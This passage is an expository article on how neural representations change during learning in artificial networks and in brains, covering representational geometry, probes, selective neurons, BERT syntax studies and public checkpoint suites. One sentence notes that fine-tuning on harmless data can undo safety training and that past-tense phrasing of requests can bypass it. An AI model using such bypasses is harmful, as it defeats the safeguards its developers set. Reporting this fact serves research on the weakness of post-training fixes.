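# How neural representations change during learning in artificial networks and in brains

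## What a representation is and how learning can change it

A representation is the pattern of activity that a stimulus evokes across many artificial units or biological neurons, together with how such patterns are arranged relative to one another. A picture of a canary evokes one pattern and a picture of an oak another, and the difference between them limits how well the rest of the system can tell the two apart. Learning changes these patterns. To track the change, researchers repeatedly record responses to a fixed set of inputs, the reference stimuli, until learning reaches its endpoint, where performance stops improving. The sequence of states the representation passes through is its trajectory.

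### Artificial networks and brains

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit holds a number called its activation. A unit multiplies each activation in the layer below it by a weight, the strength of the connection between the two units, and adds up the results. In most networks the unit then passes the sum through a nonlinear function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, left out that last step, so their three-layer network can be written as two short equations. An item, such as a canary, enters as a list of numbers x. A first table of weights W₁ turns x into activity in the middle or "hidden" layer, h = W₁x. A second table W₂ turns that activity into a prediction, ŷ = W₂h, of the item's properties y, for instance that it can move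 and fly.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which here is the sum of the squared differences between y and ŷ. Gradient descent changes every weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the upper weights the change is ΔW₂ = λ(y − ŷ)hᵀ, where λ is a small constant called the learning rate. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at its upper end and the activity at its lower end. For the lower weights, gradient descent first passes the error back through W₂, giving ΔW₁ = λW₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ. Once W₁ has changed, the same canary produces a different h, which is a change in representation. Changing W₂ alone could also improve the predictions, but the hidden layer would respond to the canary as before. Researchers can save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, at any moment of training and run the reference stimuli through it later.

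Neurons communicate mostly through brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it emits per second. This rate often depends on a property of the stimulus. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, fire most for an edge at one orientation and less as the edge tilts away from it. Plotting rate against orientation gives the neuron's tuning curve. A population response is the list of firing rates across many neurons, the counterpart of h. Neurons connect at synapses, whose strengths correspond roughly to weights and change with experience. In Hebbian change, the best-known kind, a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Nobody can copy out all of a brain's synaptic strengths to make a checkpoint. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) estimates that the human brain has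 about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand synapses each. Experimenters instead record the activity of a sample of neurons, or a coarser signal such as blood flow, while the animal or person learns.

### Patterns as points in a space

A list of activations can also serve as a set of coordinates. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe a brain region's representation as a space with one axis per neuron, in which each stimulus is a point. They define the representation by the geometry of these points. The same description fits a layer of an artificial network.

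Saxe and colleagues, for example, used four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can both move, and each item has one property of its own. The canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The hidden layer of their network first separates animals from plants, and only later separates bird from fish and tree from flower. The numbers below show this progression, simplified to whole values. Early in training, one unit responds to the items. Later, two units that had not responded before do so as well.

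| Item | Early: unit 1 | Later: unit 1 | Later: unit 2 | Later: unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Oak | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rose | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A decoder, or probe, is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from the activity. It is usually linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Early in training, a decoder that labels an item "animal" whenever unit 1 is above zero is always right. No decoder can distinguish the canary from the salmon at this stage, because their patterns are identical. Later in training, a decoder can distinguish them by the sign of unit 2.

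The other basic tool is the dissimilarity matrix, a table of how different the responses to each pair of stimuli are. One common choice of difference is the squared distance: subtract the two patterns unit by unit, square each result and add them up. For canary and oak late in training this gives 2² + 1² + (−1)² = 6. The full table early in training is:

| Early | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
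| Canary | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Oak | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rose | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

And later:

| Later | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Salmon | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Oak | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Rose | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The distance from canary to salmon has gone from 0 to 4, and the distance from canary to oak from 4 to 6. Unit 1, which carries the difference between animals and plants, has not changed; the extra 2 in the canary–oak distance comes from the new detail about which animal and which plant. An experimenter who looked only at canary and oak might conclude that the network had got better at telling animals from plants, when it was already perfect. The animal–plant decoder scores 100 percent at both times, so its accuracy shows none of the changes in between. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that, in general, many different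 geometries allow the same two classes to be told apart, so decoding and distances measure different things. Similarity scores, which reduce the comparison of two whole representations to one number, involve further choices.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Philosophers and some neuroscientists require more of a representation than that it varies with the stimulus. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) repeats a complaint that machine learning researchers use the word for almost anything causally between input and output. He proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He gives the example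 of a street map of Toronto. If someone could only use the map to mop up spilled milk, it would still carry information about the streets, but not in a form that guided the person's behaviour.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, quantify similar intuitions with two measures. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about a feature that the neural response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for. Specificity can fall because a network has learned more. Suppose the four items above occur equally often and the feature is "animal or plant". Early in training, the hidden layer scores 1 on both measures. Later, its sensitivity is still 1, but its specificity has fallen to one half, because one of the two bits of variability now concerns which animal or which plant.

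They add two further dimensions. One is invariance, meaning that the response does not depend on other features once the feature of interest is fixed. In their example, if only red apples are ripe, a response to colour looks just like a response to ripeness, and an experimenter needs ripe green apples to tell the two apart. The four-item example has the same flaw. Everything in it that moves is an animal, so a decoder for "moves" and a decoder for "animal" are the same decoder.

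The last dimension is functionality, which is whether later processing uses the information. Decoding cannot establish this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a layer can hold leftover information that later computation never uses. If the weights leading out of unit 2 were all zero, a probe would still tell canary from salmon perfectly, but the difference would not affect the network's predictions. Interventions are better evidence. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Salzman, Britten and Newsome, who electrically stimulated monkey neurons that prefer one direction of motion and found that the animals' reports shifted towards that direction.

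### The kinds of change

Learning can make patterns separate or merge. It can add or remove dimensions, rotate the whole arrangement, or move it to other neurons. Several of these changes often happen together.

The network's representations of canary and salmon separated during learning. If the network went on to a task in which only the difference between animals and plants mattered, the distance between these two representations could shrink back towards 0, which is called merging. Both separation and merging occur in people. In *Gradual change of cortical representations with growing visual expertise for synthetic shapes*, cortical responses to recurring shapes spread apart between the first and third sessions, while responses to shapes that did not recur drew together. This is evidence only about the responses' relative positions, because sampling noise dominated the measured movement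 of each shape's average pattern from one run to the next.

Learning can also merge two codes for the same thing. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, one pair of colours (blue and green) signalled which of two contexts applied, and a second pair (pink and khaki) signalled the same two contexts. Early in learning, a cell's preference between contexts with the first pair did not predict its preference with the second (a correlation of −0.15, not significant). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a linear decoder trained on one pair of colours worked on the other. This can happen without the individual patterns becoming alike, as long as a single boundary separates the contexts in both pairs.

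Responses also vary from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, so each stimulus occupies a cloud of points, often called a manifold. Two clouds become easier to tell apart if their centres move apart or if the clouds shrink. In perceptual learning, practice improves fine visual judgements. According to *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models*, this improvement came mainly from shrinkage, and stronger signals contributed little. The paper tested this on artificial networks, human brain scans and recordings from monkeys. A table of distances between average responses would not show most of this change, because it leaves out the spread of each cloud.

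Dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which the patterns spread out. In the example it rises from one to three, but learning can also lower it. Corbo, Caglar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric reshaping of task-relevant representations in the primary visual cortex*, trained mice to respond to one orientation but not another. In V1, the clouds for the two orientations were more compact and lower-dimensional than in untrained mice, and they moved further apart as each trial went on. The untrained mice only watched the stimuli, so some of the difference may come from doing a task rather than from having learned it.

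Rotating a code changes how single units respond but preserves every distance. If we rotate the later code by 45 degrees in the plane of units 1 and 2, the canary becomes (1.41, 0, 0) and the salmon (0, −1.41, 0), while oak and rose become (−0.71, 0.71, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71, −1). Unit 1 used to respond equally to both animals and now doesn't respond to salmon. The squared distance between canary and salmon is still 4, and between canary and oak it is still 6. The network's predictions stay exactly the same if W₂ is rotated to match, but they become wrong if W₂ is left unchanged. Saxe and colleagues found that training in their network determines the hidden code only up to such a rotation, so there is no reason to expect a single unit to represent "animal".

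A code can also move to other neurons, for example if unit 1 goes silent and a previously silent unit starts responding as unit 1 did. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point out that the dissimilarity matrix stays the same when neurons swap responses or when the code is rotated, so although tuning determines geometry, many sets of tuning curves give the same geometry. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, connect this to representational drift, in which neurons keep changing what they respond to while behaviour stays stable. In one model they review, the tuning of single neurons to position changes dramatically while the similarities between positions stay nearly constant, so whether the code has changed depends on which of the two is measured.

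### One training run, several biological time scales

A network usually begins with small random weights, which Saxe and colleagues treat as a state of essentially no knowledge. A single optimisation then forms all of its representations. Animals get their representations from processes that run at very different speeds, and Zador warns that using the word "learning" for both animals and networks obscures this difference. Neuroscientists use it to mean a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience, while machine learning researchers use it for any extraction of regularities from data into the weights. A network's training therefore has to stand in for both evolution and a lifetime of experience.

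Evolution is the slowest process, and it cannot set synapses one by one. By Zador's estimate, the human genome holds at most about a gigabyte, while listing the brain's connections would take some 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about a million times more than the genome can hold. The genome can instead carry rules for wiring, which can be enough to produce quite specific abilities. For example, deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own. How inherited structure affects later learning is less clear. Zador argues that it lets animals learn very quickly. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, however, networks whose starting weights came from a compressed artificial "genome" performed better at the outset but then followed the same course as networks with random starting weights, so the inherited structure did not speed up learning in those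 experiments.

Development takes months or years and combines growth with experience. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of awake infants as they looked at pictures from 12 categories. They obtained usable data from 101 infants at two months and 44 at nine months. Responses in high-level visual cortex already distinguished animate from inanimate things at two months. After controlling for size, colour and two measures of shape, the correlation with an idealised animate–inanimate pattern was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Two-month-olds have already had weeks of visual experience, so the early structure is not necessarily inborn.

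Adult learning of a laboratory task takes days to months and builds on what is already in place, including what the animal learned in earlier experiments. In *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history*, Latimer and Freedman (2023) compared four monkeys that sorted directions of motion into two arbitrary categories. Two had trained only on that task, while the other two had first learned to judge whether two directions were exactly the same. All four reached a median score of at least 90 percent per session, but their parietal cortex, a region involved in such decisions, encoded the task differently. In the monkeys with the earlier training, neurons encoded the precise direction of motion more strongly. These monkeys also made more category errors when the two directions they had to compare were close together. With only two monkeys in each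 group, training history is not the only possible explanation, and Latimer and Freedman acknowledge that the monkeys may have used different strategies.

An animal in the first session of such an experiment is therefore closer to a network that has already learned something related than to a randomly initialised one. In *Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition*, both mice and artificial agents learned two simpler tasks before a task that combined them. Early in the combined task, their population activity varied along much the same directions as when they were experts at the simpler tasks, which may be why both learned the combination quickly.

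## Reasons for and against studying the course of learning

Following a network through training takes more work than examining it once at the end. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, argued that the extra work is worth doing. The title is her name for interpreting a model from its final state alone. She compares training to evolution. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing Christian hospitality, and it is hard to see that the bird is being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's habits evolved. A researcher who finds a neat pattern in a trained network and assigns it a purpose may be making the same kind of mistake. The pattern may have lost its original function, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect that never had one.

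Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *Position*. They describe models as snapshots of a process, and they object to the habit of correcting a model's faults after training without asking how the faults arose. They propose to judge progress by whether researchers can do three increasingly difficult things: predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training procedures that reliably produce the properties they want.

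### Leftovers from early training

The best-studied candidate for a leftover is the class-selective neuron, a unit in an image-classifying network that responds strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to all the others. Researchers measure this selectivity with the index (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and b is its average for the rest. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

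When researchers ablated class-selective units in trained networks (set their activations to zero), overall accuracy often hardly changed, even though a unit that responds selectively to cats looks like the means by which the network recognises them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation cannot show whether a network needs to learn selectivity. If several units carry the same information, removing one does little damage, even when the information is essential. They therefore added a penalty on selectivity to the loss, so that the network had to learn with less of it. In one network (ResNet18, trained on a set of small photographs), reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2 percent. In another, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percent.

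This still doesn't explain why networks develop selective units at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) computed the selectivity index after every epoch, or full pass through the training images, in ResNet-50, a larger network. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers. Ablating the most selective units did more harm in the first epochs than later on, although the pattern was weak in one of the three groups of layers. The team then penalised selectivity strongly in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. Networks penalised from the beginning stayed less accurate throughout training, while those penalised only after one epoch or later did almost as well as networks with no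 penalty.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in these layers are left over from a brief period when the network needed them. Some of their other results suggest that the need was less strict. At every epoch, removing units at random did more damage than removing the most selective ones. A network also recovered when they lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, though recovery took more than 20 further epochs. Lasting damage therefore required a penalty that began at the start of training and never stopped. The weakest penalty they tried made little difference. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra said that preventing networks from developing these neurons improves performance. That fits the results of Leavitt and Morcos's milder penalties, but the strong penalty from the first epoch made performance worse.

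This case supports a weaker claim than the one about tailbones. Experiments on finished networks had already shown that these neurons were largely dispensable. Studying them during training provided an explanation of why they exist and showed that the same penalty can be harmful or harmless depending on when it starts.

### Syntactic attention and grammar

In another experiment, the finished models gave almost no sign that a structure mattered. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT is a transformer, a type of network that contains components called attention heads. For each word, a head divides a fixed amount of weight among the words of the text and gathers information from each in proportion to its weight. Some heads come to specialise in a grammatical relation. In "the dog chased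 a red ball", one head might link "ball" with the adjective "red". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

To measure it, they took the word with the most attention to or from a given word as a head's prediction of that word's grammatical parent. They chose the best head for each type of relation and calculated how often the predictions were correct across 1,000 newspaper documents with annotated grammar. For grammatical ability they used BLiMP, a test of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable ("These patients do respect themselves") and the other is not ("These patients do respect himself"). The model is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 0.5.

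In all three training runs, the loss fell steeply over a stretch of 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention jumped at the start of this stretch and then levelled off, and the grammar score turned upwards later in it. Chen and colleagues dated each onset to the time t at which the curve f bends upwards most sharply, where [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)] is largest for a chosen interval Δ.

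An order of events like this is only suggestive. Across 25 fully trained BERT models that differed in random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training), the amount of syntactic attention predicted neither the loss nor the grammar score. So the team added a term to the loss during training, equal to λ times the strongest attention between each pair of grammatically linked words, summed over all such pairs. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs for each condition.

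| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

With a constant penalty, neither onset was clearly visible and the grammar score stayed low, though above chance. Rewarding syntactic attention made the model worse at its main task and did little to improve its grammar. In the rewarded models, grammar began to improve before syntactic attention had levelled off, so syntactic attention may only need to reach a certain threshold. This would also explain why the 25 finished models showed no correlation between the two. If all of them had passed the threshold, the remaining differences in syntactic attention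 would not affect grammar.

The team also varied how long the penalty lasted. A short penalty made syntactic attention appear sooner and more strongly once it was lifted. After a long one, the jump never came. At around 6,000 steps, models under the penalty began to improve in a different way, apparently by using words further away in the text. Lifting the penalty during this change produced the worst models on every measure. Whenever syntactic attention appeared, grammar improved afterward. Because this order held even when the experimenters changed when syntactic attention appeared, coincidence is a much less likely explanation than for ordinary runs.

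It is less certain that syntax was the cause. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and models under the constant penalty paid less attention to nearby words in general, so the penalty may have harmed grammar by damaging the use of local context. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause could be a pattern closely associated with syntactic attention. The small gain from the short penalty had also disappeared by 300,000 steps. The experiment still supports the conclusion Chen drew from it in a later talk, *Misleading Endpoints*, that a structure can look unrelated to performance at the end of training even if it had a causal role near the beginning.

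### Equal performance, different insides

The monkeys that Latimer and Freedman compared reached similar scores with different neural codes, apparently because of their earlier training. Artificial networks allow a cleaner test of this effect. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on pairs of networks that were trained on the same tasks in two different orders and then given the same further training. After 10,000 updates, average accuracies were 98.60 and 98.48 percent, but the two networks in a pair still disagreed on 2.7 percent of inputs. A score for the trace of training order in their representations averaged 0.15 over 20 pairs, with a 95 percent interval of 0.144 to 0.164. Longer training might still remove the difference.

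The two-layer network from the previous section shows how much a representation can change while the outputs stay the same. If we double the activity of unit 1 and halve the weights leading out of it, every prediction is unchanged, but the squared distance from canary to oak rises from 6 to 18, while the distance from canary to salmon stays at 4. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analysed this freedom in networks of the same kind and found that robustness to noise in the weights ties the representation to the task, while good generalisation and robustness to noise in the input do not. Similar representations in two systems may therefore reflect a shared need for robustness to noise in the weights as well as a shared task.

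Networks that produce the same outputs in different ways can behave differently once the inputs change. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing as opening brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on strings like those in training. When tested on strings such as ")(" and "())(", which satisfy only the counting rule, some networks accepted them and others rejected them. A third, smaller group judged them by the first symbol alone, accepting "())(" and rejecting ")(".

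This third rule is wrong for half of the invalid strings in the training data, so those networks must have been doing something else on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the network learned the rule early and later suppressed it, but only for the kinds of string it saw in training. Two findings support this. Other networks of the same simple design went through periods when they scored like the first-symbol group on the unfamiliar strings, and only networks trained without weight decay followed the rule. Weight decay steadily pulls all weights towards zero, which may remove unused parts of the network. If the suggestion is right, ordinary tests can miss a leftover rule that still controls what a network does in unfamiliar conditions.

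Finished networks can also differ because some are further along in learning than others. Saphra describes facing this problem after she and her coauthors found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. One cluster might merely have been an earlier stage of the other. Checkpoints showed that networks near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better one. The researchers could not have distinguished slow learners from stuck networks using a single snapshot of each.

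### Patterns that recur across training and seeds

A pattern in one snapshot may be an accident of that network. Biderman and colleagues give the example "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects". They cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which followed several mechanisms across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the overall mechanisms were consistent but the individual neurons taking part changed considerably. A claim about neuron 347 is therefore at the wrong level of description. The untrained network is also a useful control, because some interpretation methods give plausible results even on networks with random weights.

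*How a model got its weights* describes a study that tracked when an ability emerged in language models and intervened on the components that might produce it. "Lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and Trott and a colleague tested when the models begin to represent the two differently, using human judgements as the standard. The models improved sharply after about 1,000 training steps. At the same time, two of the four attention heads in one layer of the smallest model began to attend to the informative word ("marinated" or "friendly"). The researchers then disabled the heads that attended to this word at each checkpoint in turn. This made no difference early on, when the model could not yet tell the meanings apart, but it reduced performance later. The effect was only partial, especially in larger models, where other heads had a similar function.

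Saphra told Quanta that if a structure and a behaviour go together across many random seeds, with everything else held constant, they are probably linked. Agreement across seeds protects against accidents of a single run, but the experiments above show that it cannot replace an intervention. In the BERT study, syntactic attention and grammatical performance were not correlated across 25 seeds, even though training without syntactic attention harmed grammar. Li and colleagues found that networks whose attention followed the nesting of familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones, yet ablation showed that some of the heads responsible for the pattern worked against the rule. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for caution with this kind of task, since many different attention patterns, including uninterpretable ones,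 allow near-perfect performance on bracket languages.

### Predicting and steering training

Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, already let developers predict a language model's final loss well from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. These formulas use no information about the model's representations, so prediction does not always require understanding the process. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this and count prediction as a sign of understanding, not as proof of it.

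For other properties, the course of training has been more informative. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work on memorisation, where a language model reproduces passages of its training text. In that work, partly trained checkpoints of a large model predicted what it would finally memorise better than smaller, fully trained models did. Predicting exactly which passages a model will memorise is still an open problem.

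Intervention depends more directly on the trajectory, because the same change can help or harm depending on its timing. In the BERT study, lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps was harmless or slightly helpful, while lifting it a few thousand steps later gave the worst results. A developer who saw only final scores would not know which moments to avoid. Design is much further off. For example, Biderman and colleagues report that no known training method makes an image generator show women in each profession in the proportions given by official employment statistics, and that even giving the training images those proportions does not work.

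### Objections and replies

A network's training history can affect its output only through its present weights, so experiments on the finished network can in principle answer any question about what it now does. Saphra accepts part of this argument, agreeing that studying only the trained model can show that certain neurons respond to a certain property, or that some kind of information is still accessible.

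Her reply concerns how people interpret interventions in practice. One part of a network may still produce an old, useless signal that another part cancels. Disabling the second part lets the signal through and damages performance, so that part looks essential to the task, although the network could have done without both. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility about earlier studies that removed syntactic attention heads from trained models. Their alternative, adding a penalty during training, has a similar weakness because it can change more than its target. Removing a structure after training tests whether the finished network depends on it, while penalizing it during training tests whether the network needs it in order to learn.

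A more practical obstacle is that companies rarely release checkpoints of their large models, and outsiders even more rarely see more than one training run. Saphra recommends public collections of checkpoints and says using them adds very little work. That depends on how closely spaced the checkpoints are. Of the 25 published BERT models, only five come with intermediate checkpoints, and these are too far apart to show when syntactic attention jumps. Chen and colleagues had to train their own models and analysed only the first 300,000 steps of a planned million because later training became unstable.

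A developmental explanation can also be as speculative as any other. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that selective neurons appear early because the untrained network behaves almost linearly and so finds crude shortcuts, but they do not know how early selectivity helps later learning. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed to explain networks through the sudden changes, or phase transitions, in which new structure forms, and listed ways the plan could fail. Most structure might form gradually. Sudden changes might be too frequent for anyone to pick out the important ones, or so large that each involves most of the network. Researchers might also understand each change separately but be unable to combine them into an account of the whole network. In the discussion that followed, co-author Daniel Murfet guessed that examining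 the transition itself would be enough, without replaying training step by step.

Saphra answers the charge of storytelling by saying that causal claims require interventions, as in biology, where researchers expose bacteria to antibiotics to study resistance. Her comparison with evolution understates how easily researchers can intervene on networks. They can retrain a small network with one condition changed as often as their budget allows, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of the cuckoo that way.

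Others doubt that the field needs such explanations, since engineers improve models by trial and error and can reduce immediate harms by correcting a model after training. Biderman and colleagues agree that both methods work and that short-term corrections are often necessary, but they object that such corrections are brittle. Further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and putting a request in the past tense can bypass it.

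### Objective, architecture and learning rule

Some neuroscientists favour studying learning for a different reason. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed that the brain optimises cost functions, which play the role of the loss, and that these differ between brain areas and over development. Richards and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, developed this idea into a research programme. They argued that neuroscientists should try to explain brains in terms of objectives, architectures and learning rules, the three things a designer specifies in an artificial network.

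Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that neuroscientists should ask how the brain "learns to work" instead of how it works, because the learning rule and the architecture may have short descriptions even if the trained system does not. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, its knowledge is held in millions of weights that nobody can summarise in a way that people can follow. Similarly, three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but no short list of rules gives strong play at Go. Lillicrap and Kording expect knowledge of the everyday world to resemble Go, because no general principle would let anyone derive such facts as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. They allow that someone may yet find a compact description of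 trained networks.

A short description of how a network learns may not amount to understanding it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) points out that researchers already know every connection in an artificial network, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the entire training experience, but still have to work out what it would mean to understand how the network computes.

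Lillicrap and Kording's argument supports studying learning more than it supports studying trajectories. If the weights of one trained network are too complicated to summarise, so are the weights at each of a hundred checkpoints. They also think representations in brains may be extremely hard to understand. But they suggest asking which objective, architecture and learning dynamics would have produced the representations that experimenters measure, and trajectories can help answer that. The network of Saxe and colleagues learned to separate animals from plants before it learned to separate canary from salmon. A different learning rule might acquire both distinctions at once and arrive at the same final representations. A few recordings made during learning would distinguish the two rules, but recordings made only at the end would not.

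## Recording a network or a brain while it learns

Recordings show the order of events during learning only if the gaps between recordings are shorter than the events. For an artificial network, the gaps depend on which checkpoints the researchers saved. Experimenters recording from a brain must also find the same neurons again on later days and keep the animal's behaviour comparable. Even then, neural responses may change for reasons other than learning.

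### Public checkpoint suites

Training a language model is expensive, so many studies rely on checkpoints that others have released. Pythia, a 2023 suite of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, is still a common choice. Each model trained for 143,000 steps, or weight updates, and has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs with different random seeds for each of five smaller sizes, bringing the total to ten per size.

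Pythia learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is little by current standards. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released all the intermediate checkpoints of two larger models, with 7 and 32 billion weights. These cover initial training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and the later stages that produce a reasoning model. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo 3, has also released many intermediate checkpoints of a newer model, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*. Some other open releases have more widely spaced checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes checkpoints from each major stage of training, which are better suited to comparing stages than to studying change within one.

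The newest suite, *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026), makes controlled experiments easier. It contains 386 saved states from models that generate text by removing noise, along with ordinary next-word predictors for comparison. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order, so they have processed the same text by any given step. Each saved state includes everything needed to resume training, so a researcher can start a second run from any state, change one condition and use the original run as the control.

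### Choosing the checkpoints

Suppose researchers can analyse only 20 moments in a Pythia run. Evenly spaced moments would be 7,526 steps apart, so the second would come after 5 percent of the run. The researchers could instead double the step number each time (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 131,072) and add the final step.

| Part of the run | Evenly spaced | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 (untrained) | 1 | 1 |
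| Steps 1 to 1,430 (first 1 percent) | 0 | 11 |
| Steps 1,431 to 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Steps 10,001 to 143,000 | 18 | 5 |

The even schedule misses much of the early learning. In the runs that van der Wal and colleagues analysed, models began to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, and their accuracy on multiple-choice questions began to rise around step 1,000. By step 10,000, probes could read nearly as much information about grammar and meaning from the models' activity as they ever would. The even schedule would jump from an untrained network to one that had already learned most of this, so it would not show what the network learned first.

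When runs differ in length, the share of a run completed can be a poor guide to how much training a model has had. The earliest OLMoE checkpoint used in *Output Dilution* (2026) was at step 5,000 of about 1.2 million, or 0.4 percent of the way through. But by then the model had been trained on 20 billion tokens, about as many as Pythia at step 10,000. The first trained state in the SwaFlow release comes later still, at 40 billion tokens. To fill this kind of gap, the developers of OLMo 2 retrained their 1-billion-weight model from its original starting point and saved it every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the new run is not identical to the original because training at this scale is not fully deterministic. Both runs have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so researchers can check how far they diverged.

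Doubling has the opposite weakness of leaving long gaps late in training. In the Pythia runs, the statistics of the weights changed qualitatively at around steps 58,000 to 73,000 and again at around 94,000 to 114,000, depending on model size. With a doubling schedule, these changes could be dated only from the checkpoints at steps 65,536 and 131,072. Many studies therefore sample densely at first and then at regular, wider intervals. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Another option is to use a small model to find the interesting period. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), the study of how models learn to distinguish the meanings of words such as "lamb", analysed all 154 checkpoints of the smallest model and only 20 of a model with 410 million weights.

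When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, a large change between two neighbouring ones may only reflect a long gap between them. The learning rate can also distort the comparison. Most training runs raise it at the start and then lower it gradually. In Pythia, the directions that the probes relied on shifted fastest at around step 2,000, when the learning rate was highest, and more slowly as it fell. Representations may therefore change more slowly because the learning rate has fallen, rather than because the network has learned what it needed. For this reason, Oba and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the start.

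### Seeds and reference stimuli

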